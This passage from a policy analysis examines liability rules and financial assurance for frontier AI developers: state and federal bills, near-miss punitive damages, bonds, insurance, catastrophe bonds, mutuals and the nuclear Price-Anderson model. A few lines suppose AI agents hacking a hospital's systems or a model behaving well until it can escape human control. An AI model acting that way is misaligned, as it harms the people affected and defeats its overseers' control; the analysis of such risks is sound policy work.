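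**Open-weight releases.** An open-weight model is one whose numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Under the bill, a company that releases weights is strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them or of any model derived from them. This clause goes furthest beyond the common law, because the company has no control over the model after release. Supporters can point out that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and that the company cannot recall it. The five-year period may limit liability less than it appears to, because the bill separately makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause and does not say whether that general rule still applies after five years.

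**Exempt parties.** The act imposes no liability on customers who deploy a model, firms that build products on it, resellers, cloud providers, end users, toolmakers or universities, if they are independent of the developer. Other law still applies to them, so a terrorist who used a model to attack a city would remain liable. The exemption protects businesses that cannot test or repair a model, but it also means the act has no effect on a customer who deploys one carelessly.

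**Void indemnities.** Developers often use contracts to make their customers cover legal claims. The bill cancels any term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend one. Read literally, the bill would also cancel liability insurance, since an insurer is not a frontier developer and promises to indemnify and defend its policyholder. A court would probably reject that reading, because the institute's stated aim is to protect smaller companies, but a legislature could prevent the dispute by exempting insurers.

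The remaining clauses make claims easier to bring. A developer cannot argue in its defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Victims can sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and terms of service cannot force them into arbitration. A state attorney general can also seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap where critical infrastructure is involved. However, the strict liability section doesn't prohibit anything a developer could violate. A state could apply the act wherever the harm occurred, as long as people there had access to the model. Developers would almost certainly challenge that reach as unconstitutional.

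The ARCH Act does not require insurance, a bond or any other financial assurance. A laboratory with $10 billion would therefore owe victims more than it does now, but it would still have only $10 billion to pay them.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed other liability rules, which differ mainly in what the claimant would have to prove.

| Proposal | Possible defendants | What makes them liable | Who could bring a case | Stage |
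|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Their model caused catastrophic harm; no fault needed | Victims; state attorney general | Model bill for states |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of any AI system, and some deployers | Careless design or warnings, a broken express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Individuals and classes of individuals; federal and state attorneys general | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
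| CLAIM Act | Developers of AI agents | Their agent caused harm, even if they took reasonable care | People harmed, including third parties | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | For developers, lack of reasonable safeguards; for operators, knowledge that the agent would act recklessly | Federal and state prosecutors; victims in civil cases | Announced in October 2026 |

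The AI LEAD Act, the Durbin–Hawley bill that would classify AI systems as products, doesn't single out frontier developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summary defines an AI system so broadly that much ordinary software would qualify. The sponsors present the bill as equal treatment for AI and other products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley asks why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a harmful chatbot.

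The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) would make developers strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if they took all possible care. It is unclear how much this adds. As in most states, a claimant who objects to a model's design must normally prove that there was a reasonable alternative. The bill includes this requirement for negligence claims but doesn't specify whether it also applies to strict liability claims. The claimant doesn't have to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill doesn't define the phrase.

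The hospital might not be able to sue under the bill. The bill's headings refer to harm to businesses, and its definition of a claimant includes companies, but the clause that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The injured patient could sue and, if the developer were insolvent, could collect from the logistics firm that deployed the agent. That firm could then seek reimbursement from the developer. The ARCH Act would exempt the same firm. Making the deployer liable as a backup helps when the deployer is a large bank, but a logistics firm with $2 million would add almost nothing.

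Representative Lori Trahan's proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, is much closer to true strict liability. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the discussion draft on October 7, 2026. The draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The hospital would therefore no longer need to identify a precaution the developer had failed to take. The draft would also make it easier for third parties, such as the hospital, to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Unlike the ARCH Act, it is aimed at harm from agents generally, so the hospital could sue over harm that falls short of a catastrophe.

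Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would instead change the federal hacking law, which is hard to use against a developer because it requires intent. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that their bill would make a developer liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This is essentially a negligence standard. Shortly before the announcement, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported Hawley as saying that the bill would cover "reckless" design. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, and is harder to prove than negligence.

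Negligence is a common standard in civil cases but an unusual one in criminal cases. Murphy said executives could go to prison, and many lawyers would object to imprisoning someone for a risk they should have noticed but did not. The civil side matters more for the hospital because the hacking law already lets victims recover the costs of an interrupted service. If the bill kept that rule, the hospital could claim financial losses that it might not recover under negligence law.

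Paul Ohm went further at the same hearing, urging Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, though he also praised the common law's ability to adapt. The two positions are compatible, since judges can apply negligence to new facts on their own but seldom create a new category of strict liability.

None of the three proposals is law. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Hawley and Murphy introduced their bill, but Hawley's release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they announced it. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, without identifying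 a particular bill.

### A bill to limit liability

Illinois legislators considered the opposite approach in SB 3444. The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have had to publish safety and transparency reports to qualify. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing.

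The ARCH Act would make developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they had not been careless, whereas SB 3444 would have required more than carelessness for liability at roughly the same level of harm. Under SB 3444, a developer that negligently skipped the $60 million precaution in the earlier example would have owed nothing for the resulting $100 billion disaster, as long as its conduct fell short of recklessness. It would still have been liable for negligently causing a small accident.

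OpenAI supported SB 3444. Its spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said the approach focused on serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned against a "patchwork" of inconsistent state requirements and asked for a national framework. The bill would have stopped applying if Congress passed an overlapping law. These are reasons for uniform rules focused on the largest models, but not for excusing negligence, since Congress could also make negligence or strict liability the uniform standard.

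A better argument for immunity is that it could encourage disclosure. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices. A developer that describes a weakness gives future claimants evidence against it, so the threat of lawsuits may encourage silence. Immunity would remove that threat, and the information disclosed might help prevent accidents. But Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks without giving them immunity in return. A state that can require disclosure has little reason to give up victims' claims in exchange, unless immunity brings out information that developers would otherwise withhold.

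### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's proposal addresses losses so large that no court could collect damages for them. After a near miss, the court would add punitive damages based on the catastrophe that could have happened, even if the developer had not been malicious or reckless.

The award depends on three numbers, all estimated as of the time the developer released the model. Let *L* be the loss from the catastrophe, *p* its probability, and *q* the probability of a near miss for which a victim can claim compensation. The punitive award is:

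*D* = *pL* / *q*

Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, so *pL* is $1 billion. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a compensable near miss, the award is $1 billion divided by 0.1, or $10 billion. Before release, the developer has a 10 per cent chance of paying $10 billion and therefore expects to pay $1 billion, exactly the expected loss from the catastrophe. (If several near misses could occur, *q* should be their expected number, or the developer would pay too much.)

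The developer now has a reason to spend up to $500 million on a precaution that halves both probabilities, although it would never have paid damages for the catastrophe itself. This incentive is the proposal's main attraction, and no other form of liability creates it for human extinction.

The constitutional limit on punitive damages is a serious obstacle. Suppose a court treats the hospital break-in, with its $40 million loss, as the near miss. A $10 billion award would be 250 times that loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned punitive damages of 145 times the compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. An award of nine times the hospital's loss would be $360 million. Before release, the developer's expected punitive damages would then be $36 million, less than 4 per cent of the $1 billion that the formula requires.

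Defenders of the proposal can cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award of 526 times the actual loss. The plurality considered the much greater harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the relevant potential harm was harm to the claimant, and that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Almost all of a $10 trillion loss would fall on people other than the hospital. The Court also considers how reprehensible the conduct was, so an award against a developer that was neither malicious nor reckless would be especially hard to defend.

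A statute might help, because courts give legislatures more freedom than juries to set penalties. Legislators could make the developer pay the state a fine after a near miss, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply. Without such a change, American courts are unlikely to uphold awards as large as the formula requires.

Estimating *p* is just as difficult. If the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000,000, the award should be $100 million, and if it is 1 in 100, the award should be $1 trillion. Experts could defend very different figures, and a jury that had just heard about an alarming accident might choose one that was too high. The court needs only the ratio *p*/*q*, so it could instead estimate how many near misses of this kind would occur for each catastrophe, which is 1,000 in the example. Investigators can sometimes help with that estimate, for instance by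 working out which safeguards failed and which one finally stopped the agent, but they would have no actual catastrophes to count.

If *q*, the chance of a compensable near miss, were 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the award would rise to $100 billion, more than some laboratories could pay. The formula therefore works worst for dangers that give little warning, such as a model that behaves well until it can escape human control.

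The proposal may also encourage developers to prevent warnings instead of disasters. The table shows how different precautions would change a developer's expected payment, depending on whether the court always awards $10 billion or calculates a new award from the true probabilities.

| Effect of the precaution | Expected loss from catastrophe | Expected payment if the award stays at $10 billion | Expected payment if the court recalculates |
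|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Halves both probabilities | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Halves only the chance of a near miss | $1 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Halves only the chance of a catastrophe | $500 million | $1 billion | $500 million |

With a fixed award, the developer could save $500 million by training its model to avoid small, visible failures while leaving the larger danger unchanged, but would save nothing by reducing only the larger danger. To address this, Weil would award more where the precautions that prevent the smaller accident also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This helps if the court can tell which precautions do both. Recalculating the award would solve the problem completely, but only if the court knew how each precaution had changed *p* and *q*, which even the developer might not know.

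Developers can hide a near miss more easily than they can prevent one. An agent may enter and leave a system without the system's owner noticing, and then nobody sues. The state transparency laws require developers to report some incidents, but a developer facing a $10 billion award would have a strong financial reason to risk a $1 million fine. A legislature that adopted Weil's proposal would therefore need far heavier penalties for concealment.

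## Bonds, compulsory insurance and industry pools

Stricter liability does not increase what a developer can pay, so a legislature that wanted victims paid after a large disaster would also have to require financial assurance. This is proof, before any harm occurs, that the money will be available. The money could come from the developer, a surety, an insurer, investors or rival developers. Whoever provides it has some reason to care how safely the developer works, but may not be able to find out.

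Nearly all these arrangements depend on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that compulsory insurance does little if companies do not expect courts to hold them liable, because premiums then no longer reflect risk. Under Illinois's SB 3444, for instance, an insurer would have had no reason to charge for catastrophes caused by mere negligence, or to investigate that risk.

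### Deposits and surety bonds

A developer makes a cash deposit by giving money to a trustee, who invests it safely and pays victims after a judgment or settlement. Without the trust, the company's lenders and suppliers could claim the same money in a bankruptcy.

Each year, the deposit costs the developer the difference between the return its investors expect and the return the deposit earns. If investors expect 8 per cent and government bonds yield 4 per cent, a $20 billion deposit costs 4 per cent of $20 billion, or $800 million a year. For a young company whose investors expect 20 per cent, the cost is $3.2 billion a year.

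Some laboratories could now afford a compulsory deposit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October 2026 prospectus as showing about $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could therefore pay a $20 billion judgment out of cash, which was much less certain when Trout examined the question in 2025. But Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing, so the cash may be spent before a disaster happens. A deposit would keep part of it available.

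The main weakness of a deposit is that nobody monitors the developer. The trustee checks the balance, not the models.

With a surety bond, the surety commits its own money to pay victims, and the developer pays it a yearly fee. The fee is commonly 1 to 3 per cent of the bond, or $200 million to $600 million for a $20 billion bond. The surety can reclaim from the developer whatever it pays to victims, so the bond creates little moral hazard.

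A surety's monitoring depends on the developer's wealth. A surety for Google would expect repayment even after a $20 billion disaster, so it would study Google's credit and ignore its AI models. A surety for a laboratory that might go bankrupt has more reason to inspect, but it could protect itself more easily by demanding collateral. If it demanded the full $20 billion, the laboratory would bear the cost of setting that money aside and also pay the surety's fee.

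Size is another problem. For bonds that protect the federal government, a surety may not normally keep more than a tenth of its capital and surplus at risk on one bond. Under that rule, the sureties sharing a $20 billion bond would need combined capital and surplus of at least $200 billion.

### What $20 billion of insurance would cost

A liability insurer has a reason to monitor even a rich developer, because it pays judgments and settlements up to the policy limit without seeking repayment from the developer. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers insurers to the private auditors that developers would hire under several recent bills. An auditor that depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, but an insurer has a reason to be strict because it pays the claims. Weil would have insurers reassess a developer when it starts a new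 frontier training run or releases a model's weights, and continue cover only if the developer fixes the problems they find.

However, the insurer has a financial stake in losses only up to the policy limit, and never beyond its own capital. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme losses. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

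Suppose there is a 0.2 per cent chance each year of a loss that uses up a $20 billion policy. Expected claims are 0.002 × $20 billion, or $40 million a year, one-twentieth of the cost of the deposit. No insurer would sell the policy at that price, because it must also cover its expenses and have $20 billion available in the year of the disaster. A rough formula for the premium is:

premium = *pL* + *rC* + *e*

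Here *p* is the yearly probability of a full claim, *L* is the policy limit, *C* is the capital the insurer keeps ready, *r* is the extra return its investors want on that capital, and *e* is its expenses. If *r* is 4 per cent and the insurer writes only this policy, it needs the full $20 billion in capital and must charge at least $840 million. The deposit also costs the developer $840 million, including the expected loss from the 0.2 per cent chance of losing it.

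Insurance is cheaper than a deposit only when the same capital can back several policies. With ten independent policies of this kind, the chance of two full claims in one year is about 1 in 5,600, so an insurer might decide that $20 billion was enough for all ten. Each policy would then carry $80 million in capital costs, and its premium would fall to $120 million plus expenses. Frontier AI is badly suited to sharing capital this way because there are few developers and a flaw in one company's model may also exist in another's.

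Uncertainty about *p* raises the price further. If an underwriter thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.02, 0.2 or 2 per cent, the average is 0.74 per cent and expected claims are $148 million, compared with $40 million at 0.2 per cent. The high estimate raises the average much more than the low estimate lowers it.

Insurers usually add a further margin because they dislike risks they cannot estimate. Weil describes this surcharge as a tax on opacity and misalignment, since a developer could reduce it by letting the insurer's experts test its models. This is right for uncertainty that testing can remove, but even a completely open developer would pay extra because nobody knows how often an unprecedented disaster will happen.

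Trout gives typical premiums for other technology risks and reports what insurers said they might charge for catastrophic AI cover. The table applies those rates to a $20 billion policy, although the insurers gave their AI estimates for policies of a few hundred million dollars.

| Basis for the price | Yearly premium as a share of the limit | Yearly cost of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims at a 0.2 per cent risk | 0.2 per cent | $40 million |
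| Typical cyber insurance | 0.05 to 0.5 per cent | $10 million to $100 million |
| Typical professional liability cover for technology companies | 0.3 to 3 per cent | $60 million to $600 million |
| Insurers' indications for catastrophic AI cover | About 6 to 10 per cent | $1.2 billion to $2 billion |

At 6 per cent, a developer with enough cash would save at least $360 million a year by making the deposit instead, assuming the true risk is 0.2 per cent. If legislators allow either method, the richest companies will therefore probably choose the deposit, which involves no monitor.

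### What insurers will cover now

No insurer offers a frontier developer anything close to $20 billion of cover. Most business policies were written before generative AI spread and don't mention it, so they probably cover AI losses by default, which insurers call silent cover. Many insurers want to end silent cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, so it will become clear how much cover disappears at the next round of renewals.

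At the same time, a small market is growing for insurance that explicitly covers AI. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask about AI governance before offering cover. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. CSIS reports that limits in this specialty market are $25 million to $50 million per customer. A policy of that size might have covered most or all of the hospital's $40 million loss in the earlier example, but it would cover at most 0.25 per cent of a $20 billion loss.

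The developers themselves have somewhat more cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million, according to CSIS. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given indemnities with no upper limit. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate, but it is consistent with the small policies that insurers are selling.

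CSIS cites an assessment in which generative AI failed three of the nine tests that insurers commonly use to decide whether they can cover a risk. Insurers cannot put an upper limit on losses, do not know how often losses occur, and cannot see how their customers use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could lead to claims from thousands of businesses at once. It advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier. If insurers do so, a business harmed by such a failure will depend more on what the developer can pay.

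Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they share incident data and agree on standards. Trout and several of the others work for insurers or brokers, which would profit from such a market. Even they expect ordinary insurance to be insufficient for the worst dangers, such as biological weapons or a collapse of critical infrastructure. For these, they suggest catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by the developers, or a government backstop.

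### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil explain how a catastrophe bond for AI might work. A developer sets up a separate company that sells the bond to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, called the coupon. If a defined disaster occurs, the money is used to pay for it, and investors get back whatever is left when the bond matures. Victims do not depend on an insurer's ability to pay, because the full amount is already set aside.

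Investors want far more than the expected loss. Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as the expected loss plus a premium of four to six times that amount, which is high because the risk is new. They assume an expected loss of 2 per cent a year, so the coupon is 10 to 14 per cent and a $20 billion bond would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year. At the 0.2 per cent risk used above, the same formula gives only $200 million to $280 million a year, so the price depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody has measured.

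They expect much smaller amounts at first. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think regulation and investors' growing confidence could raise that cover to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

The contract must also define the disaster that triggers payment. If payment depends on a court awarding damages, it will match the developer's liability, but victims may wait for years. Payment is faster if it depends on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. But that event might occur without hurting anyone, or a disaster might happen in a way the contract doesn't cover. The contract could instead use total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments over who caused them, but a careful developer's bond would then pay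 out for a competitor's carelessness. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow when a measured event occurs and releasing it only after a court's decision.

Because bondholders do not inspect laboratories, Reti and Weil would raise or lower each developer's coupon according to an index of its safety practices, compiled from independent audits and tests. The incentive would be only as good as the index, and if developers paid for the audits, Weil's own objection to lenient auditors would apply. An AI disaster, unlike a hurricane, would probably also bring down technology shares at the same time, which gives investors another reason to avoid these bonds. They could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but that would add to the cost.

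Reti and Weil argue that even a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, because it would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But the sale might equally fail because investors distrusted the bonds' definition of the disaster.

### Mutual insurance and liability for a rival's losses

A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, who pay the premiums, share the losses and get back any surplus. Members therefore have a reason to watch one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Trout's earlier article points out that most of the best-known cases of insurers regulating effectively involve mutuals. Members can also lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear operators do, so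 it need not compete with them for expertise.

A frontier AI mutual would have very few members, which would make large claims hard to fund. Suppose it insures five developers for $20 billion each, and each has a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of a full claim. Expected claims are $200 million a year. If the mutual collects only that much, it needs a century to save $20 billion, but it has a 1 per cent chance of needing the money in its first year. It would have to buy cover from other insurers, borrow, or charge its members after the disaster. In that last case, if the member that caused the disaster was bankrupt, the other four would owe about $5 billion each.

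Friedman would make that last possibility a legal requirement. Under shared residual liability, if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to pay the rest. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover the policyholders of an insurer that fails.

In the earlier example, a laboratory with $10 billion causes a $100 billion disaster. Its rivals would owe the remaining $90 billion. A rival liable for 10 per cent of that would owe $9 billion, and if it had only $5 billion, the law would have to specify whether the others also owed the missing $4 billion. Without a cap, one company's accident could bankrupt another that had done nothing wrong.

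Friedman wants each company's share to depend on its risk, which might be estimated from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. All three measure scale, so a developer that spent $60 million on a precaution would owe the same share as before. The formula as sketched would therefore do little to reward safety.

The proposal relies more on developers monitoring each other. Each would have a financial reason to share safety tools and demand audits, and Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption for agreements to do so. But rivals also have good reasons not to let each other inspect their research, and the law would require developers to pay without giving them any right to inspect each other.

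Moral hazard is less of a problem if the other companies pay only after the company at fault has exhausted its own money. Friedman hesitates to insist on this because bankruptcy might break up a laboratory with valuable safety expertise, or let a less careful company acquire its models. A law could therefore require the other companies to start paying sooner and treat their payments as loans to the company at fault.

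### The Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear law already combines compulsory insurance with a pool of this kind. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers harm to the public from nuclear plant accidents, and Congress has extended it to 2065. Coverage for large commercial reactors comes in layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own insurance | Private insurers, in return for a yearly premium | $500 million per site |
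| The shared pool | Operators of all the reactors, after an accident at any of them | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Losses above both | No company; Congress has promised to consider further compensation | No fixed amount |

The insurance comes from American Nuclear Insurers, an association of private insurers that share the risk. Trout reports that it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on its findings.

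Operators pay nothing into the shared pool until an accident causes more than $500 million in claims. They then owe an equal share for each reactor, up to the maximum, whatever its safety record. The law limits the payment to about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the pool can raise only about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Operators must show in advance that they could pay their yearly share, for instance with a surety bond, a letter of credit or accounts showing enough cash flow.

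Above the pool, the act limits everyone's liability. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent on the operators' payments brings the money available to roughly $16.3 billion, so an accident that caused $100 billion in harm would leave about 84 per cent of the cost to Congress or the victims. In exchange, defendants give up several defences, including that they were not at fault, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The money also covers anyone who is legally liable, such as the reactor's designer, so victims don't have to work out which company can pay.

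Nobody has yet had to use the pool. The insurance covered the claims and legal costs from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, about $71 million.

When the system began in 1957, private insurers could offer only $60 million, so the government promised another $500 million. Congress replaced that promise with the operators' pool after 1975, once there were enough reactors to share the cost. The AI industry has too few companies to copy this directly. To raise $15 billion, five developers would have to pay $3 billion each, about 19 times one reactor's share. A disaster could also cause investors to abandon the industry, leaving all the developers short of money at once.

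For this reason, some proposals give the government a larger role. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses and federal reinsurance for catastrophes. This almost reverses Price-Anderson, whose industry pool covers catastrophes. CSIS also favours a federal backstop and wants Congress to prepare it in stages. If the government covered catastrophes without charging for the risk, developers would have less reason to prevent them.

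### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout proposes a scheme modelled on the nuclear industry, in which one specialised insurer covers a few companies against a few named disasters. Only frontier developers would have to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes such as attacks on critical infrastructure or the use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial strength rating. Liability would preferably be strict and fall on the developer alone.

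The law would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a business owns to insure itself. Otherwise, Google could satisfy the mandate by moving money within its own group. On the figures used above, a developer could deposit $2 billion at a yearly cost of $84 million, including the risk of losing the deposit, whereas insurance at 6 to 10 per cent would cost $120 million to $200 million. The ban would therefore cost each developer an extra $36 million to $116 million a year. In return, someone outside the company would have money at stake and the contractual power to inspect.

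Insurers told Trout that they might provide a few hundred million dollars of this cover, but Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. Under Trout's proposal, the government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a joint association like American Nuclear Insurers if the developers did not. Trout prefers the mutual because it would charge less and probably invest more in preventing losses.

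Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate requiring many developers and their business customers to each carry about $100 million in insurance for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes where the law let them, and wait to learn the risk from claims. Waiting makes sense for frequent small losses, but not for a disaster that might bankrupt the insurer the first time it happens.

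### The lesson from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, because the industry did little to improve computer security in more than two decades of selling cyber insurance. Insurers lacked data because companies concealed most attacks, and old data went out of date as attackers changed their methods. An unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

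Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, partly because a thorough inspection might have driven the customer to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and better security earned little or no discount. Even after an attack, insurers did not always learn which safeguards had been in place. The lawyers they supplied sometimes kept that information out of the record so that nobody could use it in court, which reduced the customer's liability but not the danger of attacks.

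Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, where experts agree even less about which safeguards work. They would rather have governments require companies to report incidents. Their criticism applies most strongly to a broad insurance mandate, which would recreate most of the conditions of the cyber insurance market.

Trout's narrow mandate avoids some of these conditions. A single insurer would not lose customers by inspecting them properly. With only a few policies, each worth billions, it could study every developer closely, and insurers told Trout that policies above about $100 million already get disproportionate attention. Under strict liability, developers would gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness, though they could still hide evidence that their model had caused the harm. Trout warns that under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might resist higher safety standards,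 because courts would then expect more of all its customers.

A better-organised insurer would still lack data and would not automatically know which safeguards work. Trout argues that insurers can model how a disaster would unfold instead of counting past ones, as they do for hurricanes and nuclear accidents. In Trout's case studies, insurers priced recognised dangers fairly well, even when the numbers were uncertain. They did badly with dangers they had not thought of, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and business closures during Covid. That supports insuring named scenarios, such as a model that helps attackers shut down a power grid, but the premium would not reflect any danger nobody had named.

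The two proposals are compatible. Incident reports would give Trout's insurer some of the data that cyber insurers lacked, and an insurer with billions at stake would have a strong reason to study them.

### How much cover to require

A $2 billion requirement is still only a round number. American law on space launches has a method for calculating the amount. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses a launch, it works out the maximum probable loss, and the operator must insure against that loss or prove that it could pay. For harm to the public, the maximum probable loss is the largest *L* for which:

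probability of a loss of at least *L* ≥ 1 in 10,000,000

Suppose a launch has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing or injuring at least five people, a 1-in-10-million chance of at least 40, and a 1-in-1-billion chance of at least 500. The FAA would base the insurance requirement on 40 casualties and ignore the more extreme outcome. For decades it valued each casualty at $3 million, which would make the required insurance $120 million, excluding property damage. The law also caps the requirement for harm to the public at $500 million, or at the most insurance available on the world market at a reasonable price, if that is less. It has provided for the government to pay claims above the insured amount, up to a limit, if Congress appropriates the money.

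The FAA can do this calculation because it knows the rocket's route, how debris falls and how many people live below, and it can estimate how often rockets fail. The danger also lasts only minutes or hours, whereas a frontier model may be used for years by millions of people, some of whom will try to misuse it. Laboratory tests can show whether a model can break into a network, but not how many people will ask it to, whether other safeguards will stop them, or how much damage they will do.

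The 1-in-10-million threshold would also have to change. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert put the probability of an extinction-level event at 5 per cent. Even someone who thought that estimate thousands of times too high would have to count the risk under this threshold. The maximum probable loss would then be human extinction, so the statutory cap would determine the amount of cover for every model.

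A less strict threshold would produce a usable number, but the choice of threshold would largely determine how much cover is required. If the yearly chance of a loss of at least $20 billion were 0.2 per cent, and of at least $1 trillion 0.01 per cent, a 1-in-500 threshold would require $20 billion of cover and a 1-in-10,000 threshold would require $1 trillion. Since the probabilities would be guesses, a developer and a regulator could defend very different amounts.

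Terrorism insurance offers a way to set the amount of required cover without estimating how likely an attack is. According to AI Frontiers, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office publishes a detailed attack scenario each year and asks insurers what losses it would cause. A regulator could do the same for a stolen model that shuts down a regional power grid for a week. If the estimated loss were $12 billion, developers would have to carry $12 billion of cover, however likely the attack was. The insurer would still need to estimate the probability to set the premium, and it would lose money if its estimate were too low.

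## What financial requirements did in other industries

The case for financial assurance has so far rested mostly on theory and worked examples. The field evidence comes from oil wells, factories, fuel tanks and coal mines, where pollution and accidents are common enough to count. Fair comparisons are still hard to make, because small companies may do more harm either because they cannot pay for it or because they have less experience. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, raises this problem with earlier work, including a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin. That study found fewer toxic accidents in states with strict liability, except among the smallest firms. Shavell's model predicts this pattern, since the smallest firms have the least to lose, but states that choose strict liability may also differ in other ways. Better studies follow a change in the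 law that affected only some companies.

### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it, or it may leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026). A Texas producer could avoid the cost by going out of business, which left the state with an orphan well. In June 2001 the legislature extended a bonding rule to every producer. The bonds were fairly small, at $25,000 for a company with up to ten wells and $250,000 for one with a hundred or more.

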